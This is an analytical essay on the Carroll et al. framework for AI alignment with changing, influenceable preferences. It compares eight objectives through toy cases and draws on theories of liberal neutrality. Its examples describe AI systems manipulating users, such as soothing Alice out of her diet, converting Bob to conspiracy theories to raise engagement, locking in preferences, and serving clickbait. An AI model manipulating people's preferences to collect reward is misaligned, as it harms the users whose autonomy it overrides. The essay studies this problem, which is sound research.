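# Can a Formal Objective Be Neutral About Which Preference Changes Are Legitimate?

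## A model of preferences that an AI system can change

AI alignment aims to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want. Most current methods represent a person's wants by a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that might happen, and then train the system to maximise the total. These methods assume that the person's wants don't change. But people do change their minds, and recommender systems and chatbots influence those changes. If a system can change the preferences it serves, its designer has to decide which changes count in the system's favour. A preference change is *legitimate* if the resulting preferences should have authority over what the system does, and people disagree about what makes a change legitimate. A formal rule that ranked the system's possible behaviours without taking a side in that disagreement would be convenient.

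Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight candidate rules and found that each one either rewards questionable influence or mostly recommends doing nothing. In their introductory example, a woman called Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. Alice foresaw the second request and made the first to block it, but the second comes from the person who will eat the meal.

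Carroll and colleagues then suppose that developers had trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging good habits did. The assistant soothes her, and Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt, and is truly satisfied. The Alice who made the first request might find this outcome horrifying and regard the soothing as manipulation. "Follow the latest instruction" now looks much worse, because the assistant helped produce the latest instruction. "Follow the earliest instruction" also has a drawback, since people sometimes have good reasons to give up a diet.

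### Why one fixed reward function is not enough

A fixed reward function assigns one number to each event. On the day of her first request, Alice gave a low rating to the event in which the assistant orders a burger on Friday night, but on that Friday she rates it high. A designer can use the first rating, the second or an average, but any of these choices already decides how much each rating should count, and the finished function doesn't record that the ratings differed. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) count this among the limits of aligning a system with one person's "rewards", because the approach assumes that preferences are static and it is unclear what alignment even means once they change.

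An engineer's natural reply is to include the person's frame of mind in the description of the world. The function could then score the burger low when Alice is worried about her health and high when she is not. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to read this fix. It may mean that the function scores each event by Alice's preferences at that moment. This rule is definite but contestable, because it ignores what worried Alice thinks about a burger that carefree Alice eats, which was all her first request was about. Or the fix may leave open whose evaluation to use when worried Alice and carefree Alice disagree, in which case the problem remains unsolved.

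Carroll and colleagues prove that for any rule for valuing whole histories, one can construct an ordinary decision problem with a single unchanging reward function and exactly the same best behaviour. The construction treats the complete record of everything so far as the current state of the world. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the value the rule assigns to the finished history. A single reward function can therefore represent any such rule once somebody has chosen it, but the theorem doesn't help them decide which rule to choose.

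### The parts of the model

The standard model of an AI system that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states that the world can be in, the actions that the system can take, the probabilities with which one state follows another, and a reward function. ("Markov" means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state and action.) The dynamic-reward version of Carroll and colleagues has five parts:

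- S is the set of states of the world outside the person, such as what is in Alice's kitchen.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in. Each one, written θ, is a *self*: Alice in one particular frame of mind, with the evaluations that go with it.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, such as ordering a meal, offering reassurance or doing nothing.
- T is the transition function. For each combination of current state, current self and action, it gives the probability of every possible pair of next state and next self.
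- R_θ is a reward function, one for each self. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the number that self θ assigns to the event in which the system takes action a in state s and state s′ follows.

T covers the world and the person jointly because one action can change both. Delivering Alice a burger changes what is in her kitchen and perhaps how she will feel about burgers tomorrow.

Each self has a reward function, R_θ, that assigns a number to every event, including events that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. Worried Alice has a score for the Friday burger even though Alice is no longer worried by Friday. Carroll and colleagues defend this feature on the ground that people have preferences about what should happen to them in other frames of mind, and that these preferences can matter a great deal. For example, someone who is not being manipulated can object strongly to a future in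 which she is manipulated and happy.

A *policy*, written π, specifies what the system does for each state, self and time step. Running a policy for a fixed number of steps produces a *trajectory*, the full record of states, selves and actions. For any self θ, a trajectory's score is the sum of R_θ over its steps, and EU_θ(π) is the expected score under policy π.

### Influence, objectives and ambiguity

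Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with the *inaction baseline*, which is what would happen if the system did nothing at every step. The person may well change under inaction too, and the model assigns a probability to each sequence of selves that could result. A policy *influences* the person if it changes any of those probabilities. The term implies no blame and applies to a good teacher as much as to a swindler.

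This definition of influence is broader than ordinary usage. If Alice would have drifted back to fast food on her own, an assistant that keeps her on her diet influences her, even though nobody would see her change. Influence also doesn't have to be intended. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system whose objective rewards only randomness in its own behaviour. If random behaviour happens to shift people's preferences, they say the objective creates an incentive for influence, even though the shift is only a side effect. The definition concerns only selves, so an action that changes the world without affecting how the person develops does not count as influence.

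An *objective* is a function U that assigns a number to each whole trajectory, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected U. Since a trajectory records who the person was at each step as well as what happened, U can use the scores of one self or several, including selves that never occurred. For example, it could add up the initial self's scores, or score each step by the self present at that step. The eight candidates differ mainly in choices of this kind.

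No such choice is needed if one policy has the highest EU_θ for every self, since all the selves would pick it and it is natural to call it best. *Normative ambiguity* occurs when no single policy is best for every reachable self. A self is reachable if some policy gives the person some chance of becoming it. A change of preferences is not enough to produce ambiguity, because two selves can differ a good deal in how strongly they feel and still rank the same policy first.

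### Bob and the conspiracy content

The smallest ambiguous example has one state of the world, two selves and two actions. Bob starts out as "natural Bob". At each step, the system can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist ("influenced Bob") at the next step, or do nothing, which makes him natural Bob at the next step.

Natural Bob scores each step of inaction at 10 and each step of influence at −100. Influenced Bob scores inaction at −100 and influence at 100. So natural Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even when he has become a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants the system always to show it to him, even when he has stopped being one.

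With a single state of the world, a self's total depends only on the number of influence steps. The totals over three steps are as follows.

| Steps of influence (out of 3) | Total for natural Bob | Total for influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always inaction) | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 (always influence) | −300 | 300 |

Suppose the system shows Bob the content twice and then does nothing. Bob is natural when the first item arrives and influenced during the other two steps. Natural Bob's total is still −100 − 100 + 10 = −190, because his opinion of the later steps counts in full even though Bob is influenced by then.

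Each additional step of influence lowers natural Bob's total by 110 points and raises influenced Bob's by 200, so the two selves rank the rows in opposite orders. Natural Bob ranks constant inaction first, and influenced Bob ranks constant influence first. A policy that mixes the two, or that flips a coin, is best for neither. Because no policy is best for both selves, the case is normatively ambiguous.

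That verdict does not depend on comparing the two columns. If all of influenced Bob's numbers were multiplied or divided by a thousand, he would still want constant influence most. The relative size of the columns matters only when an objective adds them together or trades one off against the other. It must then be meaningful to say that 100 points for one Bob equal 100 points for the other. Carroll and colleagues try to stay agnostic about whether such comparisons between selves make sense.

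Carroll and colleagues invented the numbers, choosing values they found plausible for a person who rates every possible event in each frame of mind. A man with a low opinion of conspiracy theorists might well report a strong wish not to see their material, and perhaps an even stronger wish not to see it if he had become one of them. The ambiguity partly depends on these choices, and it would vanish if influenced Bob also preferred inaction. An example like this can prove that an objective goes wrong somewhere, but it is not evidence of how often real users are in Bob's position.

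### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that the designer knows every reward function the person could come to have, and the probability that each action will lead from one self to another. No designer knows these things, but Carroll and colleagues sketch how one might estimate both by pooling data from many people. The sketch works only if two people in the same cognitive state evaluate events alike and go on to change alike, which is a strong assumption. They argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, because poor data cannot explain a difficulty that remains when everything about the selves is known. This seems right as far as it goes.

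The model also needs a "do nothing" action. This is easy to specify for an assistant that can stay silent, but a news feed has to show something, so it is unclear what would count as inaction.

A less visible assumption is that each self assigns a definite number to every event. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the reward-based approach for treating preferences as static and complete, among other things. The dynamic-reward model lets preferences change but still treats them as complete. If a person cannot say whether a healthier life would be worth the loss of her favourite meals, the model still gives each a score.

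A θ can contain much more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues informally define the reward function of a self as the output of the best available technique for learning how a person, as she currently is, would evaluate each event. Existing techniques may infer from a bad chess player's moves that he is trying to lose, or from clicks on misleading headlines that the reader likes being misled. Hunger, mood, false beliefs and biases all affect what is learned, which is why Carroll and colleagues speak of cognitive states instead of preferences. They would generally prefer not to count a change of belief, or the loss of appetite after breakfast, as a change of reward function. But they doubt that anyone can separate these ingredients cleanly, and they point out that trying to do so requires judgments of its own, such as whether to score events by what the person believes or by what she would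 believe if she were correctly informed.

If the assistant soothed Alice by convincing her that fast food is harmless, much of the change was in her beliefs, and her new belief is false. If it soothed her by helping her care less about a risk she fully understood, the change was closer to a change in values. The model can represent either change as a move from one θ to another, with the same two reward functions.

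Finally, a reward function of the form R_θ(s, a, s′) does not take the next self as an input. Natural Bob can give a low score to the action that turns him into a conspiracy theorist, but he cannot score the change from one self to the other. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that reward functions which also evaluate transitions between selves might better capture legitimacy and personal autonomy. While the assumption of full knowledge makes the designer's task easier than it would be in life, leaving out people's views on how they are willing to change may make it harder, because those views are an obvious place to look when deciding whose scores should count.

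## What it would mean for an objective to be neutral

"Neutral" has several established meanings, and a rule that satisfies one can fail another. Five matter for an objective that has to judge preference changes. Two concern the information the rule uses, and the other three concern how it treats the selves, what results it has, and what reasons someone could give for adopting it.

### Content and structure

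An objective is *content-neutral* if its wording never refers to what the preferences are about, such as food, politics or religion. "Maximise the initial self's total score" is content-neutral, but "ignore any preference for conspiracy theories" is not. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, is also content-neutral, because it requires a person's preferences to be consistent with one another but doesn't limit what they are for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this lack of limits a shortcoming. They think AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and such standards would probably have to refer to subject matter somewhere.

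An objective is *structurally neutral* if the behaviour it recommends depends only on the formal structure of the case. That structure comprises the states, selves, actions, transition probabilities and scores, together with which self comes first and which action counts as inaction. We can test this by comparing two cases that match in all these respects and differ only in what the formal elements represent, and checking that the objective recommends the same behaviour in both. Carroll and colleagues observe that current AI generally relies on criteria of this kind, because training maximises a sum of numbers whatever the numbers stand for.

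Every structurally neutral rule is also content-neutral, since the subject matter of a preference is part of the story and not the formal model. But a content-neutral rule may not be structurally neutral. For example, a rule that disregards any self the system brought about by lying is content-neutral because it doesn't depend on what any preference is about. But nothing in the model marks an action as a lie, so two cases with identical numbers could receive different verdicts.

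### Impartiality among selves

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers a more exact test of even-handedness. In 1952 Kenneth May proved a theorem about votes between two options. He imposed four conditions on a voting rule:

- It always returns a result, which is either a winner or a tie.
- It is anonymous: if two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
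- It is neutral: if every voter switches the two options on the ballot, the result switches too.
- It is positively responsive: if an option is winning or tied and a voter moves towards it, that option wins.

May showed that simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all four.

May uses "neutrality" for a condition on the options and "anonymity" for a condition on the voters. Applying anonymity to the selves of a changing person gives the third sense of neutrality. An objective is *impartial among selves* if exchanging the selves' reward functions, with everything else held fixed, never changes its recommendation. Of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, only the unanimity rule meets this condition. The others give special authority to a self because the designer picked it, because of when it occurs, or because it would have occurred without the system. Real-time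 reward also fails, although it looks even-handed, because it scores each step only by the self present at that step and ignores absent selves.

Impartiality does little to settle Bob's case. Suppose natural Bob and influenced Bob vote in opposite ways between constant inaction and constant influence, and some rule picks inaction. If the two selves exchange ballots, an anonymous rule must still pick inaction. But exchanging opposite ballots has the same effect as switching the options on both, so a neutral rule must now pick influence. No rule can do both, so any rule that is anonymous and neutral in May's sense must declare a tie.

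The argument covers rules that depend only on how each self ranks the two policies. Other rules can break the tie by using the size of the scores, the order in which the selves occur, or the special status of inaction, but anyone who proposes such a rule has to explain why that feature should decide.

A vote also needs a list of voters. Anonymity requires equal treatment for everyone on the list but doesn't determine who belongs on it. If the designer counts influenced Bob as two selves, one who believes the moon landings were faked and one who believes the earth is flat, the vote may go two to one in favor of influence. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that anyone applying their model must commit to a view of what counts as a cognitive state. The list also depends on the system, because a system that can change Bob in more ways makes more selves reachable.

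### Equal treatment and unequal results

The obvious way to use the size of the scores is to add up every self's total. This rule is content-neutral, structurally neutral and impartial among selves. In Bob's case it selects constant influence, as the fourth column below shows. The last column gives the sum with all of influenced Bob's scores divided by ten.

| Steps of influence (out of 3) | Natural Bob | Influenced Bob | Sum | Sum with influenced Bob's scores divided by 10 |
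|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 | −270 | 0 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 | −180 | −90 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 | −90 | −180 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 | 0 | −270 |

Dividing influenced Bob's scores by ten doesn't change his ranking of the policies, but it exactly reverses the ranking given by the sum. The sum favours the preferences of whichever Bob has the wider gap between his best and worst totals. Before the division, influenced Bob's gap is 600 points and natural Bob's is 330. So a rule that counts every self equally still favours selves who have intense feelings or who report their feelings in large numbers. Natural Bob could respond by inflating his own scores, and influenced Bob could then do the same. Carroll and colleagues describe such a contest in their defence of the Bob example and point out that it would never settle.

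Real-time reward has a different bias, towards selves that give high scores whatever the action. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the first self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the second scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves therefore always prefer inaction. Influence produces the second self at the next step, and inaction produces the first. Starting from the first self, three steps of inaction give a real-time reward of 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing twice and then doing nothing gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Maximizing real-time reward therefore favors a policy that both selves rank below doing nothing, because the second self gives higher scores. Adding up every self's total for all three steps avoids this particular mistake, since inaction gets 15 + 75 = 90 and the influencing policy gets 5 + 65 = 70.

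Political philosophers have argued over a similar gap between equal treatment and equal results when debating whether a liberal state should be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their views of what makes a life worth living. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), imagines a local authority that opens a field to any team sport. Softball players and cricketers receive the same permission, but there are too few cricketers to ever get a game together. Patten calls the equal permission "neutrality of treatment". For Patten, a policy violates "neutrality of effect" if it makes one conception of the good more or less successful relative to an appropriate baseline and the state does nothing to offset this for its rivals. Success can mean how many people hold the conception or how easily they can live by it. Patten adapts both measures from Joseph Raz, a leading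 critic of state neutrality.

For an AI system, neutrality of effect requires that the recommended behaviour favour no kind of preference in practice. We can check, against the inaction baseline, whether the system makes some selves more likely and whether it raises some selves' scores more than others'. The first check comes close to banning all influence. A system that influences nobody can still fail the second, since ordering burgers serves carefree Alice better than worried Alice even if it changes nobody's mind. Inaction passes both checks only because it is the baseline. If Bob's friends would have turned him into a conspiracy theorist anyway, a critic using a different baseline could say that doing nothing favours influenced Bob.

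Patten thinks that almost no policy has neutral effects. Boring and unpopular ways of life are harder to sustain under basic liberties than under laws that lock people into them, and a fair distribution of resources is hard on people with expensive tastes. He takes this argument partly from Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), which replies that communitarian and republican critics misread liberal theory when they charge that the liberal state ignores the social side of people's good and so is biased towards individualistic lives. Liberals don't regard the side effects of basic liberties and fair distribution as injustices, so Patten concludes that they recognise no general duty to have neutral effects. The same reasoning seems to apply to objectives. Showing that a rule favours some selves in practice is not enough to object to it, because any rule that recommends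 doing something will probably favour somebody.

### Neutral reasons

The fifth sense concerns the argument for a rule. Patten describes a *neutrality of justification* that the state violates when its fundamental reason for a policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception of the good. For objectives we need a stricter version, in which the case for the rule rests on no contested value. A rule passes if nobody affected by it could reasonably reject a premise of the best argument for it. The case for adding up all the selves' scores depends on the premise that one self's gain can make up for another's loss, which natural Bob can deny. The case for following the initial self depends on the premise that earlier selves have authority over later ones, which anyone who is glad to have changed her mind can deny.

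One of Patten's examples shows why the looser version is too easy to satisfy. A government gives one religion official status because it expects association with the majority's faith to strengthen the state's authority. The legislators have no opinion on whether the religion is true or valuable, so their reason meets the looser version, yet most people would see the policy as favouritism. Similarly, a company might train an assistant to make its users more easily contented because contented users complain less. The company need not think that contentment makes for a good life, but its reason still rests on an interest that its users may not share.

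A rule can also be neutral when the reasons for it are not. Constitution-makers might protect speech regardless of its content because they believe that open debate reveals the truth and makes people happier. Patten calls this "downstream" neutrality, since it follows from values that are not presented as neutral. His own defence of the neutral state rests on people's fair opportunity for self-determination. He therefore thinks the state owes no neutrality to conceptions of the good that reject this value, and he allows weightier considerations to override neutrality elsewhere. He contrasts downstream neutrality with "upstream" neutrality, in which a neutral standpoint comes before all other values. Thomas Nagel understood John Rawls's theory of justice in the upstream sense and argued that its supposedly neutral starting point presupposes an individualistic view of the good life. Patten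 replies that such criticism does not undermine a view whose defenders are open about the values they start from.

A designer could follow Patten by adopting a rule that treats all selves alike and saying openly that the reason is respect for autonomy. This would be a respectable position, but it would take a side about legitimacy, and the attraction of a neutral objective was that it would rank the system's behaviours without doing so. Patten's value, self-determination, is also awkward to apply to a person whom the system can change. He means by it being able to pursue the conception of the good that one in fact holds, and which conception Bob holds depends on what the system shows him.

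Philosophers disagree about how the different senses of neutrality are related. Zellentin (2009), in *Neutrality as a Twofold Concept*, argues that neutrality of impact, equality of opportunity and neutrality of justification have different strengths in different contexts. Tahzib (2019) defends a pluralist account in which neutrality has consequential, justificatory and intentional dimensions. If something like Tahzib's account applies to AI objectives, an objective could pass the tests for content, structure and impartiality and still not be neutral.

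### Three claims of different strength

The claim that no objective is neutral has three versions. The weak version is that none of the eight objectives Carroll and colleagues studied is neutral. The middle version is that no rule that uses only the formal structure can be right in every case. The strong version is that somebody must supply a value input, meaning a judgment about what matters or who has authority, before any formal objective can yield a verdict.

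One can check the weak claim objective by objective. For each of the eight, Carroll and colleagues found a toy case in which it recommends questionable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. Calling influence "questionable" is itself a judgment, and they acknowledge that their labels for the recommended policies (desirable, undesirable or hard to assess) are normative calls to which readers may object. Another finding, which depends less on intuition, is that every objective except the unanimity rule can recommend a policy that some self ranks below inaction. The unanimity rule never does this, but it privileges inaction over every other policy, which violates May's condition of neutrality between options.

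The middle claim is that structurally neutral rules exist but will sometimes be wrong, because two cases can have all the same numbers and still call for different treatment. Carroll and colleagues make this point cautiously, writing that even if a uniquely correct behaviour exists, it "may not be identifiable" from the mathematical structure alone.

A single counterexample would refute the strong claim, but no list of failed candidates could prove it. The claim is also trivially true if the mere decision to adopt a rule counts as a value input. It is more interesting when it concerns inputs that the people affected could reasonably dispute. Such an input is least likely to be found where all the selves agree, as in the case where both prefer inaction and real-time reward overrides them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that someone might defend the override and ask whether the system should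 move the person to the state with higher scores. They answer that it should respect her autonomy, given that her selves agree. This answer seems right, but it appeals to a value that a committed maximiser of satisfaction would dispute.

Carroll and colleagues write that a straightforward solution "may not exist" and that normative judgments about influence are "hard to avoid", which falls short of the strong claim. Their firmest statement is that the difficulty is inherent to handling preference change. They prove no general impossibility theorem, which would list the conditions a neutral rule must meet and show that no rule meets them all. One of their two theorems shows that any chosen trajectory objective can be turned into an ordinary decision problem. The other concerns only real-time reward, in cases with two selves where the change from one to the other is irreversible. It shows that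 if the average reward available after the change exceeds the best average without it, influence is optimal under real-time reward once the system plans far enough ahead.

The paper's stated scope is also narrower than its list of candidates. Carroll and colleagues say they consider only objectives that assign a number to each whole trajectory, but their unanimity rule is a condition on policies, and no function on trajectories can always reproduce its verdicts. Suppose inaction gives two selves 0 each, action A gives them 3 and −1, and action B gives them −1 and 3. The unanimity rule rejects A and B because each leaves one self worse off than inaction, but it accepts tossing a fair coin between them, which gives each self an expected score of 1. Under a function on trajectories, the coin toss would be worth the average of A and B, so it could be among the best policies only if A and B were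 too. A case for the strong claim therefore has to cover rules that compare whole policies, as well as rules that use facts about how a change came about.

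## What objectives that choose or weigh selves take for granted

Seven of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare specify whose scores count at each step. The eighth, the unanimity rule, compares whole policies with inaction. In the formulas below, R(θ, t) is the score that self θ assigns to what happens at step t, and the steps run from 0 to H − 1. The self present at step t is θₜ, the initial self is θ₀, and the self after the last action is θ_H. Σₜ means the sum over all steps. As before, natural Bob scores a step of inaction at 10 and a step of conspiracy content at −100, while influenced Bob scores them at −100 and 100.

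### Scoring each moment by the self who lives through it

*Real-time reward*, Σₜ R(θₜ, t), has the self present at each step score that step. The rationale is that this self is the one who experiences the moment. Recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximise total engagement come close to this objective, according to Carroll and colleagues, because each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks.

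Whether the system influences Bob depends on how far ahead it plans. Over two steps, inaction earns 10 + 10 = 20, while showing him the content twice earns −100 from natural Bob and 100 from influenced Bob, for a total of 0, so the system leaves him alone. Over three steps, inaction earns 30 and constant influence earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system influences him. Over ten steps, inaction earns 100 and constant influence earns 800. Natural Bob objects to every step of influence, but his objection counts only at the first, because influenced Bob evaluates the rest.

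Real-time reward evaluates each moment only by the preferences of the self living through it. Under this objective, making someone easier to please is acceptable whenever the later pleasure exceeds the loss from making the change.

*Myopic reward* uses the same scores, but at each step the system takes the action with the highest expected R(θₜ, t) and ignores later rewards. This is meant to remove any reason to change the person in order to collect those rewards. The system leaves natural Bob alone, since 10 is higher than −100. But if Bob has become a conspiracy theorist for some other reason, it keeps him one by showing him more conspiracy content, since 100 is higher than −100. Choosing this objective means judging that the present self's wishes decide what to do, and that an action's effect on later selves is no reason for or against it.

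Making a system myopic, so that it looks only one step ahead, doesn't remove the reward for influence either. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait earns more than real news today but leaves users disillusioned and less satisfied. A myopic system serves the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. YouTube's recommender at one time chose videos one by one, but it chose each to maximise the predicted watch time of the whole session, which depended on the videos that would follow. Carroll and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system can lead to the same behaviour as long-term planning.

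### Scoring everything by one self

*Final reward* is Σₜ R(θ_H, t). The last self scores the whole history, and the rationale is that people's judgments usually improve with time and hindsight. Of the seven objectives, this is the worst for Bob. Even with a single step, the system gets 100 for converting him and 10 for leaving him alone, because converting him also changes which self does the scoring. Over three steps, it gets 300 for converting him and 30 for leaving him alone.

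The same difficulty arises in debates about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Under one proposed test, a nudge is legitimate if the person approves of it afterwards. Richard Pettigrew's *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2022) discusses the worry that some people approve only because the nudge changed their values. Final reward has no way to discount such approval, because it rests on the assumption that the last self deserves authority however it came about.

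*Initial reward*, Σₜ R(θ₀, t), is at the other extreme, scoring every step by the preferences Bob starts with. Ignoring his later preferences does not always remove the incentive to influence them. If Bob starts in his natural state, inaction scores 30 over three steps and constant influence scores −300, so the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, constant influence scores 300 and inaction −300. Bob would return to his natural state at the next step if left alone, so the system keeps him as he is. If chance turned him back into natural Bob, the system would convert him again, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They add that updating the learned preferences from time to time may not help, since a locked-in Bob will say that he wants to stay that way.

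Lock-in can also happen without a sudden conversion. In the paper's example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximises initial reward may encourage these patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them on his own.

Serving the initial self can also change the person into someone else. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which they call the "writer's curse". Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate the life. Ambitious Derek gives high scores to the steps spent on poetry, so an assistant that maximizes initial reward will push him into it and keep pushing. Derek the poet scores each step at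 −10, but even −10,000 wouldn't change what the assistant does, because the objective counts only the initial self's scores.

Carroll and colleagues label this outcome undesirable. A defender of initial reward could answer that Derek initially wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, and some people do admire artists who make that choice. Whether the assistant wrongs Derek depends on how much authority his later, miserable self has over a plan his earlier self made, and the example doesn't settle that. It does show that consulting only the initial self doesn't prevent influence.

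The objectives also differ in which of the two men they protect. Under real-time reward, the assistant converts Bob and leaves Derek alone. Under initial reward, it leaves natural Bob alone and turns Derek into an unhappy poet. Under final reward, it pushes Derek into poetry at every step except the last, then stops, which lets him return to his ambitious frame of mind. The final Derek then gives a high score to a period he hated at the time.

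*Privileged reward* is Σₜ R(θ*, t), where θ* is the self the designer believes is the right judge. Proposals to serve a person's idealised or "true" preferences are objectives of this kind. Inaction wins by 30 to −300 if the designer picks natural Bob, but constant influence wins by 300 to −300 if she picks influenced Bob. The value judgement is at least easy to see, because someone must choose θ*. But even a well-chosen θ* might want things that turn the person into someone else, as ambitious Derek does.

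The initial-reward and final-reward objectives both select which preferences count by when the person holds them. Timing is a poor guide to which preferences should have authority, because a later judgment can be better or worse than an earlier one. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which examines people's shifting feedback on moral questions, concludes that the right target depends on why the answers differ. If the later answers reflect well-formed preferences, an AI system should probably follow them. If they reflect less deliberation about the information presented, there is a case for ignoring the change. Neither θ₀ nor θ_H shows why the preferences changed.

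### Deferring to what would have happened anyway

Two of the objectives appeal to the inaction baseline. *Natural-shifts reward* scores each step by the selves the person might have been at that step if the system had done nothing, weighted by their probabilities:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ given inaction) · R(θ, t)

The aim is to avoid lock-in by allowing for the changes people would go through without the system. Left alone, Bob stays natural, so natural Bob scores every step and inaction wins, 30 to −300. If Bob starts out influenced, influenced Bob scores only the first step. The system then shows him one item and stops, which avoids lock-in and gives a total of 100 + 10 + 10 = 120.

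The protection depends on the baseline. Suppose that without the system, Bob's friends would give him a 40% chance of being a conspiracy theorist at some later step. Showing him the content at that step scores 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20, while inaction scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−100) = −34. The system therefore shows him the content and converts him with certainty, because his friends had a 40% chance of converting him. Showing the content scores higher whenever that chance exceeds 11/31, or about 35%. The objective thus gives authority to the selves that the rest of the world would have produced, even though peer pressure and advertising helped to produce them.

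It also gives up on helping people improve on their natural development, and it can still lead the assistant to influence people in ways their later selves regret. Left alone, Derek would remain ambitious, so his ambitious self scores every step and the assistant again pushes him into poetry.

*Constrained real-time reward* rules this out. It maximises Σₜ R(θₜ, t), but only among policies that leave the probability of every sequence of selves as it would be under inaction. Bob therefore stays natural and inaction scores highest, with 30. Derek escapes his curse too. But the constraint also forbids good influence. If Bob's friends have a 40% chance of converting him, the system must leave that chance at 40%, even if a single correction would prevent his conversion. Carroll and colleagues note that changing people for the better may be the main purpose of a tutoring system or a therapy chatbot.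 The constraint implies that no influence is acceptable, which is a substantive view that few teachers would share.

| Objective | Formula | Best policy for Bob over three steps | Whose scores have authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) | Constant influence (100 against 30) | Each self's, over the moments it lives through |
| Myopic | R(θₜ, t), one step at a time | Inaction while he is natural, influence if he is already influenced | The present self's, whatever the effect on later selves |
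| Final | Σₜ R(θ_H, t) | Constant influence (300 against 30) | The last self's, however it came about |
| Initial | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) | Inaction if he starts natural, constant influence if he starts influenced | The first self's |
| Privileged | Σₜ R(θ*, t) | Inaction or constant influence, depending on θ* | Those of the self the designer picks |
| Natural-shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ given inaction) · R(θ, t) | Inaction (30 against −300) | Those of the selves that would have existed without the system |
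| Constrained real-time | Σₜ R(θₜ, t), among policies without influence | Inaction (30) | The present self's, provided the system changes nobody |

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes from this framework that each existing alignment method implicitly privileges different moments in the development of a person's preferences. That fits most of the table, but "moments" is slightly too narrow, because natural-shifts reward and privileged reward can both give authority to a self that never exists.

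Developers can make this choice without noticing it. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on users' ratings. If users rate every reply and training maximises the total over a conversation, the method resembles real-time reward. If they give one rating at the end, it resembles final reward. If the company first asks users what they want and then trains the chatbot to deliver it over long simulated conversations, it resembles initial reward. So when the company asks for users' judgments partly determines which self has authority. Carroll and colleagues describe these matches as rough. The matches assume, among other things, that the record of an interaction reveals the user's cognitive state. When it doesn't, the learned reward function mixes, in proportions nobody chose, judgments from different people in different frames of mind.

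### Giving every self a weight

A designer who finds it arbitrary to pick one self could give every self some say. Philosophers have discussed this idea mainly in relation to people's decisions about their own lives. Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that people can choose rationally when the choice will change the standards they judge it by. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that decisions that change the self have no rational basis.

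Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), gives a more hopeful answer. He wrote the book after struggling for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured remaining child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might have favoured adopting. He proposes that people in this position treat themselves as a collective of selves, each with a "local" utility function that expresses its values at one time. They should then decide by a "global" utility function, a weighted average of the local ones.

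The simplest way to apply this to Bob is to average the scores of his two selves. Compared with inaction, each step of influence lowers natural Bob's score by 110 points and raises influenced Bob's by 200. With equal weights, the average change is (−110 + 200) / 2 = +45 per step, so the system influences him. With unequal weights, the system stops influencing him once natural Bob's weight exceeds 20/31, or about 65%. Averaging lets the designer count both selves, but she still has to decide whether natural Bob's weight is above or below 65%. The natural-shifts objective also fixes the weights, by using each self's probability under inaction, which is why its break-even point was 35% for influenced Bob.

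Pettigrew's project description at the University of Bristol says that the major work of the book will be to survey ways of assigning the weights. He warns that equal weights will often favour whichever option gives a person values that suit the world he ends up in. A choice of career, for example, could depend on which career best trains people to like it. The worry applies directly to AI systems, and Simon Goldstein quotes the warning in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, a draft that adapts Pettigrew's theory. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values resemble those of the current self, so that an extreme future self counts for less.

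This would help natural Bob, but it would also help influenced Bob if he were the current self, so a milder form of lock-in returns. Resemblance also doesn't separate good changes from bad ones, because someone who overcomes a deep prejudice may end up as far from his old values as someone who acquires one.

Carroll and colleagues think that Pettigrew's framework is a significant advance, but they raise two problems. One is that if the weights change with the current self, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans. Suppose the current self always gets 70% of the weight. While Bob is natural, each step of influence scores 0.7 × (−110) + 0.3 × 200 = −17, so the system plans never to show him conspiracy content. If his friends then convert him, the same step scores 0.3 × (−110) + 0.7 × 200 = +107, and the system abandons its plan in exactly the situation natural Bob wanted it for.

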